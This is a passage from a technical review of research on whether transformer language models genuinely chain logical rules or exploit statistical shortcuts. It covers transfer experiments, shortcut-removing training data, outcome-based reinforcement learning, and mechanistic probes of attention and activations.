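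The remaining candidate is optimization. Training might be bad at finding the chaining solution, and there is evidence that it can even move a model away from it. György and colleagues report a 2023 experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, and training on examples of that problem could make it inexact. They explain this with a simple classifier trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss. Gradient descent on this loss tends toward the boundary farthest from the training examples on either side, which need not be the correct one. In their number-comparison task, the number of examples needed to reach the correct boundary grew exponentially with the length of the numbers.

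Coverage and optimization probably help explain why training leads to a procedure that works only on familiar problems, but they are not a reason to think that BERT had learned to chain rules.

### Implication graphs and node degrees

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that a network can also fail on problems that need no more than two steps. Their rules each had a single condition. A set of such rules is a directed graph, with an arrow from A to B for "A implies B", and the network had to decide whether a path of arrows led from one given node to another. They drew random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 arrows. In half the problems no path connected the two nodes, and in the other half the path had a length of 1, 2, 3 or 4. A small GPT-2-style network trained from scratch answered about 80 per cent of the problems correctly, including all the connected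 pairs and about 60 per cent of the unconnected ones.

Abbe and colleagues then built test graphs, again with 24 nodes and 24 arrows, in which every node lies on a cycle. The two nodes in question are either on opposite sides of one cycle or on two separate cycles of half the size. In the smallest version, the path between connected nodes is two steps long, and when the nodes are not connected, the search from the first node ends after visiting one other node. The network answered "connected" every time and so scored 50 per cent.

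Abbe and colleagues also worked out that the network had been behaving much like a simple predictor, which answers "not connected" if no arrow leaves the first node or no arrow enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. In terms of rules, the predictor checks whether any rule uses the starting fact and whether any rule concludes the query. Its "not connected" answers are always right, and by sampling they found that it gets about 82 per cent of the random problems right. Since it makes no mistakes on connected pairs, it must be right on roughly 64 per cent of the unconnected ones, close to the network's 60 per cent. In almost every case where the network answered "not connected", one of the two arrow counts was indeed zero. On the cycles, each node has one arrow in and one arrow out, so the predictor always answers "connected".

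This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than the rule-count experiment with BERT, because a specific rule of thumb matches both the network's average score and its individual answers. The comparison is limited, though, because this network was only about 80 per cent accurate to begin with, whereas an explanation of BERT's results has to account for near-perfect scores.

Abbe and colleagues also used the cycles as training data. In their cycle task, a graph has either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes, and the label indicates which. Any set of n − 1 arrows is equally likely in both cases, so it gives no information about the label. They measure this with the globality degree, which is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of all tokens, give useful information about the answer. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently get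 better than chance only when this number stays constant as the problems grow. They prove the negative half, that a transformer cannot do this efficiently when the number grows, for a variant of the cycle task under technical assumptions. In their experiments, a network of about 10 million parameters did not learn the task at n = 7 within 100,000 training steps.

It began to learn that size within 30,000 steps when the training data mixed in cycles of every size from 2 to 7, and it learned the sizes in order of difficulty. The easy problems helped training get started. Statistical cues may help in the same way, which complicates any plan to force chaining by removing them all, because a network can fail to learn anything from data with no local signal.

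### Decoders and later transfer tests

Since 2025, researchers have run the same kind of test on other models and with other changes of data. BERT is an encoder, which reads the whole problem at once and classifies it, whereas current language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer decoders on RP problems and tested them on LP. They compared sixteen versions with different combinations of changes to the training.

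The change that helped most on LP was training the network, on the same problem statements, both to answer each problem directly and to write out a forward-chaining derivation. An attention mask kept the direct answer from drawing on the derivation. On LP problems of depth up to 6, this training raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 points (±8.4). Letting the network attend to the problem statement in both directions, as BERT does, added 8.4 points (±7.1). So poor transfer from RP to LP depends partly on what the network is trained to produce, and not only on which problems it is trained on. On problems of depth 7 to 12, deeper than any in training, the derivations added only 5.3 points. The higher LP scores also do not show whether the direct answers now come from chaining or from merging rules.

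Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence on the generator in another task, where a network reads a logical formula and has to produce truth values that make it true. The formulas in an existing dataset had most of their material on one side. Networks trained on them lost at least 25 per cent in accuracy when the test formulas had most of it on the other side, although swapping the two sides of these formulas never changes their meaning.

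However, a transfer test can fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer decoders on RP-style problems with written forward-chaining derivations, generating new problems throughout training. The models did well on new problems with familiar predicate names, but failed when the researchers replaced one or more of the names with tokens that had never appeared in training. The models either ignored the new name in the derivation or wrote a familiar one in its place.

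Part of the cause was how the network stored names. During training, the vectors of all the unused tokens became nearly identical, so two new predicates were almost indistinguishable. The network also learned never to output those tokens. Lazić and colleagues removed much of the problem without teaching the network more logic. When they froze the vectors at their random starting values, the networks generalized to new names, and adding an attention head that copies tokens directly from the input made them more accurate.

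## Experiments that take the shortcuts out of the training data

Zhang and colleagues balanced one statistical feature, the number of rules, and closed about a quarter of the gap on the deepest LP problems. Vompa and Tammet tried to weaken many such features at once. They trained decoders with about 2 million parameters from scratch on RP problems with up to 30 predicates and depth up to 6, and kept LP and LP* for testing.

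They started with forward depth, which is still a clue to the label when the problems are balanced only by backward depth. To remove that clue, they collected 50,000 provable and 50,000 unprovable problems at each forward depth from 0 to 6.

### Partner problems with the opposite answer

Their main correction to the data, the r2 heuristic, pairs each training problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite label. The small problem from earlier has the facts A and B, the rules A ∧ B → C, C → D and D ∧ E → F, and the unprovable query F. To reverse the label, the procedure adds a rule that proves the query and deletes an existing rule whose conclusion is the query. Here it could replace D ∧ E → F with A ∧ C → F.

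| | Original | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Third rule | D ∧ E → F | A ∧ C → F |
| Label of F | False | True |
| Number of rules | 3 | 3 |
| Number of facts | 2 | 2 |
| Conditions in all rules together | 5 | 5 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 1 | 1 |
| Forward depth | 2 | 2 |
| Different predicates mentioned | 6 | 5 |

Only the last count differs, because E has disappeared. A network that chains rules gets both problems right, while one that uses only the counts that match gives both the same answer and so gets one wrong.

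Changing a problem from True to False is harder. If the query is D, replacing C → D with E → D is enough, because C → D was the only way to prove D. Larger RP problems often have several proofs, so the procedure deletes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left. It prioritises deletions that keep the remaining chains long. It replaces a deleted rule with another rule for the same conclusion 80 per cent of the time, and a deleted fact with another fact 90 per cent of the time. A few problems have no unprovable partner. For example, if all five predicates of a problem are facts, every query is provable.

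Vompa and Tammet explain with a short calculation why such pairs make counting unattractive. Suppose a linear classifier turns a list of counts φ into a score w·φ, where w is a list of weights, and answers True if the score is high. To separate a problem from its partner by a margin ε, the two scores must differ by at least ε. Their difference is w·Δφ, where Δφ is the difference between the two lists of counts, and it can't exceed ‖w‖ times ‖Δφ‖, the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The weights must therefore satisfy

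‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

The more alike the two problems in a pair are, the larger the weights must be to separate them. If each count in the example is scaled so that the maximum of 30 predicates equals 1, the two problems differ by only 1/30, and a margin of 1 requires weights of size 30 or more. Training penalizes large weights, and they would also make the score change sharply between problems that differ in irrelevant ways. If the counts are identical, no weights can separate the pair.

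The effect on the data shows up in the correlations between features and labels, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For RP problems, Vompa and Tammet report:

| Feature | Original problems | Partners | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
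| Rules per fact | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

The correlation with the rule count nearly disappears, but the correlation with the number of rules that conclude the query falls only to about a quarter. The correlation with the ratio of rules to facts hardly falls.

The near-zero values are also averages over two groups with opposite tendencies. Problems with more rules tend to be labeled True among the originals and False among their partners. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network able to tell the groups apart could apply the right tendency to each. The editing may make the groups distinguishable, because it chooses conditions by depth, while the RP sampler chooses them at random. A network using this shortcut might even do fairly well on LP, where having more rules also correlates with True (0.416). The heuristic therefore removes simple cues, but a combination of features may still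 reveal the answer.

### Two-way visibility and written derivations

The other two changes concern what the network can read and what it has to output. In a standard decoder, each position can draw only on earlier text. Suppose a problem lists C → D before A ∧ B → C. If the network marks C as proved at the second rule, it can't pass that result back to the first, so a later position has to apply C → D. The generator shuffles the rules, so about half of all such pairs are in this order. Vompa and Tammet let all positions in the problem statement attend to each other and kept the one-way restriction only for the output.

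In joint training, they trained the same weights on a direct answer and a forward-chaining derivation, placed in that order after each problem. For the query D in the small problem, the derivation establishes C and then D. For an unprovable query, it continues until no rule adds anything. The attention mask hides the derivation from the direct answer, so any benefit must come through the shared weights. For instance, a component that learned to match conditions with proved predicates for the derivation might also help produce the direct answer. Mixing direct answers and derivations as separate training examples worked about equally well, with 85.3 per cent on LP against 85.7 for the combined format.

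### When removing a shortcut leaves nothing to learn from

Vompa and Tammet compared all sixteen combinations of these three changes and a fourth, the inclusion of feed-forward blocks. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct for the eight versions without feed-forward blocks, on problems with up to 30 predicates and a depth of up to 6. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Changes to training | RP | LP |
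|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| Partners | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| Two-way visibility | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| Two-way visibility and partners | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Joint training | 92.6 | 66.3 |
| Joint training and partners | 93.0 | 77.7 |
| Joint training and two-way visibility | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| All three | 98.4 | 85.7 |

Averaged over all sixteen versions, joint training raised accuracy on LP by 18.9 points and two-way visibility raised it by 8.4, while the feed-forward blocks made no reliable difference (−2.4 ± 5.7). The effect of the partners depended on joint training. They added 7.1 points (±3.0) with it, but changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (±7.8) without it, where individual results ranged from a gain of 8.8 points to a loss of 9.9.

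The partners lowered accuracy most on RP, the kind of problem the networks had trained on. Without joint training, the average drop there was 27.5 points, and three of the four affected versions scored between 53 and 56 per cent. Those networks had learned almost nothing, so they hadn't replaced the shortcut with reasoning.

Vompa and Tammet attribute this to the loss of a learning signal. A network learns through small changes to its weights, each of which has to reduce the error a little. Even crude use of the rule count does this on the original data but not on the paired data, where several steps have to work together before the final label becomes more predictable. A single True or False at the end gives little information about which step to improve. The cycle task of Abbe and colleagues poses a similar obstacle, because no small part of its input is informative. A written derivation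 provides the missing signal, because the network can learn to write the first line by finding one rule whose conditions are all facts.

Partners also double the amount of training data, which could explain some of the gain. To test this, Vompa and Tammet trained versions with joint training and two-way visibility on half as many original problems plus their partners, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on LP rose from 76.9 to 85.1 per cent, almost the same as the 85.2 per cent reached with the full dataset and partners. The gain varied widely across three runs (±6.4 points), but it doesn't seem to come from the extra data.

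### More layers

The average of 85.7 per cent on LP includes much lower scores on the deepest problems. Eight-layer networks with all three changes scored between 65 and 71 per cent on LP at depth 5, depending on the width of their vectors, and between 59 and 63 per cent at depth 6. They scored at least 92 per cent on RP problems of the same depths. In principle, eight layers are enough for six rounds of chaining.

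Joint training also helped little in networks too shallow to chain. With two layers, it added about 2 points on LP at depth 2. With four layers, it added 15 points at depth 2 but only 3 at depth 6.

Vompa and Tammet then kept the training data fixed and increased the number of layers to as many as 128. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on LP problems with up to 30 predicates. The training problems had depths up to 6.

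| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Direct answers came within one point of written reasoning at every trained depth in networks with at least 48 layers for LP, 24 for LP* and 16 for RP. Beyond the trained depths, adding layers narrowed the gap on LP but didn't close it, and the 96-layer network did worse than the 64-layer one.

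Enlarging the eight-layer network in other ways, or training it for longer, didn't have this effect. Raising the number of attention heads from 4 to as many as 16 never took LP accuracy above 93.0 per cent, and training four times as long gave 87.2 per cent. Adding layers without joint training didn't help either. A 16-layer network trained on direct answers alone scored 52.3 per cent even on RP.

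Vompa and Tammet applied a single layer eight times, so every pass used the same weights, as in Zhang and colleagues' hand-set BERT. With feed-forward blocks, this network averaged 95.9 per cent on LP, compared with 89.1 per cent for eight separate layers.

The deep networks' scores are the best evidence so far that correcting the training can produce a procedure that works on more than one sampler. A network trained only on RP couldn't get 99.9 per cent of LP problems right by using cues found only in RP, or by relying solely on a feature as loosely tied to the label as the rule count. A score of 85.7 per cent could still have involved a lot of statistical guessing.

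The scores don't show whether the networks chain rules or use an exact parallel shortcut, however. With 48 layers for six steps, they could do either, or a mixture. A later section discusses probes of these same networks that bear on the question. The networks also had help that ordinary language models lack, because a learned tag marked each token as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query.

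### Rewards for the final answer alone

Joint training supplies correct derivations, but many current language models instead learn to reason through reinforcement learning with outcome-based rewards, in which the model writes its own steps and is rewarded only if the final answer is right. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simplified setting, when this can teach a network to follow a chain.

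The task's input lists the arrows of two separate chains with n nodes each, in any order, followed by a starting node. In terms of rules, each arrow is a rule with one condition, and the starting node is the only fact. The network writes one node after another until it writes the last node of either chain, and it earns a reward if that node ends the chain that contains the starting node. At each step, the network can move forward to the next node along the chain, move backward, or jump elsewhere, and the reward doesn't penalize detours. A network that mostly steps backward and only occasionally forward can still earn nearly the full reward after a very long walk.

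By the theorem, training leads to forward steps if a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. The training time needed grows only with the square of n, and the trained network makes a forward step with probability as close to 1 as desired, even from starting points farther away than any in training. If instead every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

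The proof turns on jumps to a distant node. Once the network has made one, the symmetry of the task makes it equally likely to finish on either chain. The probability of a correct answer from a starting node v is therefore

S(v) = (1 − h(v)) · S₀(v) + ½ · h(v),

where h(v) is the probability of at least one such jump and S₀(v) is the probability of a correct answer without one. An untrained network that starts far from the end almost certainly jumps at some point, so h(v) is almost 1 and S(v) almost ½. A slightly stronger tendency to step forward hardly changes that, so the rewards don't favour it. If the start is one step from the end, a forward step earns the reward at once. Because the network treats all nodes alike at the start, what it learns near the end of a chain also applies in the middle.

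Ran-Milo and colleagues prove this for a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax in its attention. They train only the attention weights and assume a small initial preference for forward over backward steps. Their positive result also excludes training problems of intermediate difficulty, a restriction they think is an artefact of the proof. They found the same pattern in experiments that dropped most of these assumptions.

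They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another. On problems of complexity 15, the model scored 52.9 per cent after training only on problems that hard, and 96.2 per cent after training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15. It still scored 91.6 per cent when the mixture stopped at complexity 10. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so easy examples help only when combined with harder ones.

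The theorem concerns steps that the network writes out, and doesn't show that its layers chain rules when it answers directly. Training with rewards also doesn't by itself remove a dependence on the training sampler. When Vompa and Tammet trained their best models further on RP with rewards, one method barely changed transfer to other samplers, and another made accuracy worse as problems got deeper. Rewarding correct individual steps as well as the final answer didn't change this.

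### Controls built into the generator

Outcome-based rewards also reinforce any shortcut that leads to the right answer, so the design of the problems matters. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator called ScaleLogic that is designed to prevent shortcuts from the start, whereas r2 edits existing problems. Each ScaleLogic problem lists facts, rules and several candidate conclusions, normally four, of which exactly one follows.

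The generator grows a proof tree of the same target depth backward from each candidate. It leaves one tree intact and breaks each of the others by removing a random fact or rule. In versions of the logic that include "not", it may instead reverse one statement. All four candidates share one list of rules, so the total number of rules doesn't reveal which one is provable. Each new condition in a tree gets a predicate that appears nowhere else, so every conclusion has only one derivation. The number of alternative proofs, which Zhang and colleagues had raised to make LP*, therefore can't serve as a clue either.

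The generator also adds up to five distractor rules. At least one side of each distractor consists entirely of new predicates, so the rule never makes another candidate provable. Finally, the generator shuffles the facts, rules and candidates and replaces the predicates with new random five-letter strings for each problem.

Some cues can remain even in this design. If the removed rule is the one that concludes a candidate, a network may be able to reject that candidate just by finding that no rule concludes it. The same shortcut worked for about half of the unprovable statements in Clark and colleagues' datasets. It should be much rarer here, because the removed item can come from anywhere in the tree. In a chain of 12 single-condition rules from one fact, only one of the 13 removable items is the rule that concludes the candidate. The strict design also gives each conclusion only one derivation,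 so a model never has to deal with the loops and alternative proofs that are common in RP and LP*. Success on ScaleLogic is therefore weak evidence about those problems.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these problems with outcome-based rewards and counted the training steps it needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy. In the version of the logic that corresponds to definite clauses, they compared three ways of choosing the training problems. When depth increased gradually during training, doubling the target depth multiplied the number of steps by about 2.5. With a constant mixture of depths, the factor was about 3.2, and with only the deepest problems it was about 5.1.

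The easy problems reduced the compute needed for training here but weren't necessary, whereas in the theorem they are. The theorem describes how training time grows with chain length for a network that starts with only a slight preference for the right direction, but Qwen3-4B had already learned a good deal of reasoning from other data.

In the richest version of the logic, training on deeper problems also extended the range of depths the model could solve. The two models trained to the greatest depths, 12 and 14, still fell to the level of guessing on problems about three times as deep as the deepest in their training data.

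## Reading a proof tree out of a model's attention

Even perfect scores on several samplers would not show whether a network chains rules or merges them, so researchers have also looked for the proof tree inside trained networks. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct the tree from attention weights. They hypothesized that a model that reasons in steps attends to the statements the proof needs, and that its attention reflects where each statement belongs in the tree.

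### How MechanisticProbe works

Hou and colleagues studied two models on three tasks. They fine-tuned (further trained) a pretrained GPT-2 to pick the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. They treat this as a tree of depth 1, with the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as the root. LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, answered puzzles from ProofWriter, a collection of facts and rules in simple English with their proofs, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). LLaMA saw four solved examples in its prompt, and for ProofWriter they also used a fine-tuned version.

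On a text of 100 tokens, LLaMA has millions of attention weights. MechanisticProbe reduces them in four steps:

1. Keep only the weights from the last token, because the model predicts its answer from that position.
2. Average over the heads in each layer, which leaves one weight per layer for each earlier token.
3. For LLaMA, average over the tokens of each statement, so that a whole fact or rule gets one number per layer. The question also counts as one unit, with the highest weight among its tokens.
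4. For LLaMA, leave out the layers whose attention the model hardly needs for the task, such as 13 of the 32 for ProofWriter with four examples.

Each statement is now represented by a short list of numbers, one per remaining layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares that list with the lists of statements whose labels are known and copies the label of the most similar ones. It first predicts whether the statement is useful, meaning part of the proof, and then predicts the height of each useful statement in the tree. In these tasks, the trees have a single node at each height above the leaves, so the heights determine the tree. Hou and colleagues chose this simple classifier because a more powerful one might learn to solve the puzzles itself.

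They measure both decisions with the F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, averaged so that rare classes count as much as common ones. They then compare it with the F1 score that the same probe gets from a model with random, untrained weights:

score = (F1 − F1 untrained) / (1 − F1 untrained)

For k = 2, the probe identified the useful numbers with an F1 of 96.8 per cent from the attention of the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 48.6 per cent from that of an untrained one. The score is therefore (96.8 − 48.6) / (100 − 48.6), or 93.7 out of 100. A score of 0 would mean that the trained model's attention was no more informative than the untrained model's.

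### What the probe found

On the number task, the fine-tuned models scored high on both decisions. GPT-2 without fine-tuning, which got none of the answers right, scored low.

| | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| Useful numbers, fine-tuned | 93.7 | 78.7 |
| Height, fine-tuned | 98.1 | 93.9 |
| Useful numbers, not fine-tuned | 5.9 | 22.3 |
| Height, not fine-tuned | 20.7 | 1.1 |

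The two decisions also became readable at different layers. The score for useful numbers was high within the first few layers, but the height score wasn't high until layer 10 of 12. Hou and colleagues conclude that the lower layers find the k smallest numbers and the upper layers choose among them. When they lengthened the lists to 64 numbers and raised k to 32, accuracy fell to about 15 per cent. The height score dropped to zero at around k = 20, while the score for useful numbers stayed above 30. This fits a two-step procedure whose second step fails first.

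The results for LLaMA on ProofWriter were more mixed. The table covers problems that need one rule application, grouped by the number of statements.

| Statements | Useful, four examples | Useful, fine-tuned | Height, four examples | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 12 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| 24 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The fine-tuned LLaMA answered all of these problems correctly, yet with 24 statements the probe could hardly tell which ones the model needed. The model may have combined the relevant fact and rule at some other position, where attention from the end of the text doesn't show it. On ARC, by contrast, the probe identified the useful statements well in trees of depth 1, with a score of 97.5 (and 61.7 for height), although LLaMA answered only 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly. High probe scores and high accuracy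 therefore don't always occur together.

### Pruning heads and predicting errors

A network can encode a tree that it never uses, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. To check for this, they removed attention heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2. Some heads attend mainly to numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, and others to particular positions in the list. Removing the 10 per cent of heads most sensitive to rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40 per cent most sensitive to position made little difference.

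Hou and colleagues conclude that the model reasons by following the tree in its attention. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes and so would need the rank-sensitive heads, whether or not it followed the order of the tree. They also didn't repeat the test on ProofWriter, where the question of rule-chaining arises.

For LLaMA, given four examples in its prompt, they tested instead whether probe scores predict right answers. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and computed accuracy and probe scores for each sample. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the score for useful statements. They then negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10 per cent on problems with a height score below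 0.7 and rose by around 4 per cent on those with high scores.

These links are consistent with a model that answers well when it follows the proof, but they could also come from differences in difficulty between problems. Increasing the number of statements from 4 to 24 lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 95.1 to 86.1 per cent and its height score from 93.3 to 80.3, so a sample with many long problems would tend to score lower on both.

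### Trees too shallow to need a chain

A more serious limitation of the ProofWriter test is that Hou and colleagues kept only trees of depth 0 or 1, dropping the 30 per cent of problems with deeper trees. They explain why with a depth-2 example, which asks whether Erin is white given the statements "Erin is cold", "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white". A model can derive that Erin is rough and then that she is white, or it can merge the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white" and apply that to Erin. Nobody knows in advance which order a model uses, so there is no single correct tree to look for.

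That was a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removed every problem on which chaining and rule composition differ. In a tree of depth 0, the answer is already among the facts. In a tree of depth 1, the facts are at height 0 and the single rule is at height 1, so assigning heights amounts to telling facts from rules, which a network that only counted rules would also need to do. When a problem had two statements, one fact and one rule, the probe separated them perfectly even in an untrained LLaMA, presumably from cues such as their order or length.

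The choice of baseline also limits the result. A high score shows that training put information about the tree into the attention weights, but it can't show that a network chains rules, because the baseline is an untrained network. A more informative control, which Hou and colleagues did not run, would be a trained network that gets high accuracy through a known shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' RP-trained BERT, which failed on deep LP problems, would be a candidate. If the probe scored such a network as high as one that chains rules, a high score would be little evidence about the procedure a network uses.

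### A transformer that climbs a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small network on one task and worked out what each layer does. The network has six layers with one attention head each and about 1.2 million parameters. Its input lists the arrows of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then a goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. It must write the path from the root to the goal. In terms of rules, the root is the only fact, each arrow is a rule with one condition, and the goal is the query. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

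Take a tree with the arrows R → A, R → B, A → C, A → D and B → E, and the goal E. Starting from the root R, the network has to choose between A and B, and the arrows out of R don't reveal which is right. The information is at the other end, so the network works backward from the goal:

- In layer 1, the head copies each arrow's source to the position of its target, so that the position of E in B → E also holds B. It copies the goal E to the last position in the text, where the network will make its prediction.
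- In layer 2, the head looks for the arrow that ends in E and copies its source, B, to the last position.
- In layer 3, the head looks for the arrow that ends in B and copies R.

The network now has the path from R through B to E and can output B. This is backward chaining, which starts from the query and looks for a rule that concludes it, then for a rule that concludes that rule's condition, and so on. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that move up one level. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so the six layers can climb five.

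They checked this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another input where, according to the account, it should compute the same thing. If the account is right, performance should not drop. The head in layer 3, for example, should depend only on which node is two steps above the goal. So they took pairs of trees that had the same node in that position but otherwise differed, and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. They did the same for each layer with the corresponding node. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance.

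On longer paths the account still held for the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the network confidently wrong. Causal scrubbing could therefore fail, and it did where the account was incomplete. It gives much stronger evidence than a probe score because it checks whether the answer depends on one particular node at each layer, whereas a probe can score highly on a tree that the network encodes but doesn't use.

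### Longer paths

When the goal is more than five steps away, the network combines stretches of the path that it has worked out in parallel. It uses spare positions in the text, such as commas, as working memory. Each spare position starts at a node and climbs from there in the same way as the last position does. Most positions usually start at a particular node, and they begin climbing before the network has read the goal. If the last position has climbed from the goal to B, and a spare position holds a path from A down to B, the network can copy that path to the last position and jump straight to A.

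Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to read these partial paths from the spare positions after layer 4, and it recovered them with an F1 of 92.8 per cent. They then overwrote those positions with activations from another tree. This had no effect for goals up to four steps away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. The spare positions therefore matter only when the path is too long for the model to climb from the goal in its available layers.

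The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that raises the probability of the current node's children and lowers that of the tree's leaves, which favours a child that leads further down over a dead end. This often gives the right answer on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few branches along it. When Brinkmann and colleagues left this mechanism and the spare positions untouched in a further round of scrubbing, they recovered most of the network's performance at all path lengths.

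This small network thus combines three methods, which its 99.7 per cent accuracy does not reveal. It does chain step by step, but it reaches at most five steps from any one position. On longer paths, it takes a parallel shortcut, chaining from several nodes at once and joining the partial paths, with a guess based on the shape of the tree as a fallback.

The result holds for one network on one task. Every rule has a single condition, and only one path leads to each node, so the network never has to check whether several conditions are all proved. Brinkmann and colleagues used separate tokens for the start and end of an arrow, which makes the matching easier. They trained the network on shuffled lists of arrows but analysed only inputs that list the arrows from the leaves upward. Their preliminary observations suggest that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with small variations.

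Networks trained on related tasks have learned other mechanisms. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers trained to search graphs merge paths. The vector for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and the network combines these sets so that the distance covered grows exponentially. This accounts for almost all the examples, although other heuristics may apply to some. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer trained to predict shortest paths, which relies on distances between the vectors for the graph's edges, and contrasts this with Brinkmann and colleagues' layer-by-layer climb. All three tasks involve finding a path, so the type of task does not determine which procedure a network will learn.

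### Recent probes of large models

More recent work has moved from attention weights to activations, and to models that write out their reasoning. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the structure of ProofWriter proofs in Qwen3 models. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is like a tree except that one result can support several later ones. In one of their examples, "Fiona is green" supports the final conclusion both directly and through a longer chain.

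They gave the model the full problem followed by a single statement from the proof, and averaged the activations over that statement. Linear probes then predicted the statement's depth, its distance from other statements, and whether two statements were directly connected. They rebuilt the graph from these predictions. In Qwen3-14B this worked best in the middle layers, around layer 25. In the example they show in detail, the probes recovered five of the six true connections at layer 22, along with a few false ones.

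This test goes beyond depth 1, and its baselines are better than an untrained network. Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with versions that were given the statement without the problem, given only which words it contained, or trained on shuffled labels. All three did far worse, so the activations must contain something the model computed from the problem as a whole. But none of these baselines is a model that answers through a shortcut. The probes are also given only the statements of the correct proof, so the test doesn't require separating them from irrelevant ones, which was the harder half of Hou and colleagues' test on ProofWriter. About 90 per cent of statement pairs one level apart are directly connected, so predicting the depths correctly already gives most of the connections.

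Zhong and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took 121 problems that Qwen3-4B had originally got wrong and let it continue three times from the first 384 tokens of its reasoning. It got 47 of the 363 answers right. Nudging the activations toward the correct proof graph raised this to 63, and two more nudges later in the text raised it to 73. On problems that the model had originally got right, the nudges hardly changed the results. This is some evidence that the model uses the information that the probes detect. However, the nudge is computed from the correct proof, so it may give the model information it hadn't worked out. The comparison is also with no nudge at all, so it doesn't show how much a random nudge of the same size would change the results.

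In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small binary trees and asked for the shortest path between two or three nodes. They trained probes to read depth and distance from the activations at the nodes of the model's final answer. The distance probe still worked on trees deeper than those it was trained on, but the depth probe carried over only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3. Deleting the directions the probes found lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the same number of the strongest directions in the model's activations during its reasoning.

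Dawes and colleagues caution that such a deletion can also damage other information correlated with the tree, so it doesn't identify the variables the model computes with. Their prompt also includes a drawing of the tree. A model that reads a tree from its input will naturally represent it, but in a rule puzzle the model has to find the tree among dozens of rules. They compare the probes with shuffled trees and the deletions with random or principal directions, but again they don't test a model known to rely on a shortcut.

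Vompa and Tammet come closest to providing the missing control. They tested whether the provability of each predicate in an LP problem, including intermediate predicates, could be read from the activations of their own decoders. Their probe needs no training, so it can't have learned the logic itself. A network that merges rules could skip the intermediate predicates, but within the trained depths, their provability became clearer across the whole problem statement as the number of layers grew.

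The trend matches the transfer results, where direct answers on LP also improved with more layers. The probe therefore finds weaker traces of chaining in networks that handle a new sampler less well. Comparing these networks with each other is more useful than comparing them with random weights, but they differ in size as well as in procedure. Joint training had also taught them to write derivations that name the proved predicates, so those predicates could be easy to read from the activations even if the direct answer doesn't depend on them.

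## How a model that does not chain rules can still show a tree inside

A probe can find some of the information in a proof tree, such as which statements are useful and how they connect, even in a network that never derives the proof's intermediate conclusions. The network may need that information or produce it as a by-product.

Four rules that lead from the fact A to the query E (A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E) are enough to show how this can happen. In a real puzzle, the fact and the rules would be scattered among dozens of other statements.

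### Finding the useful statements

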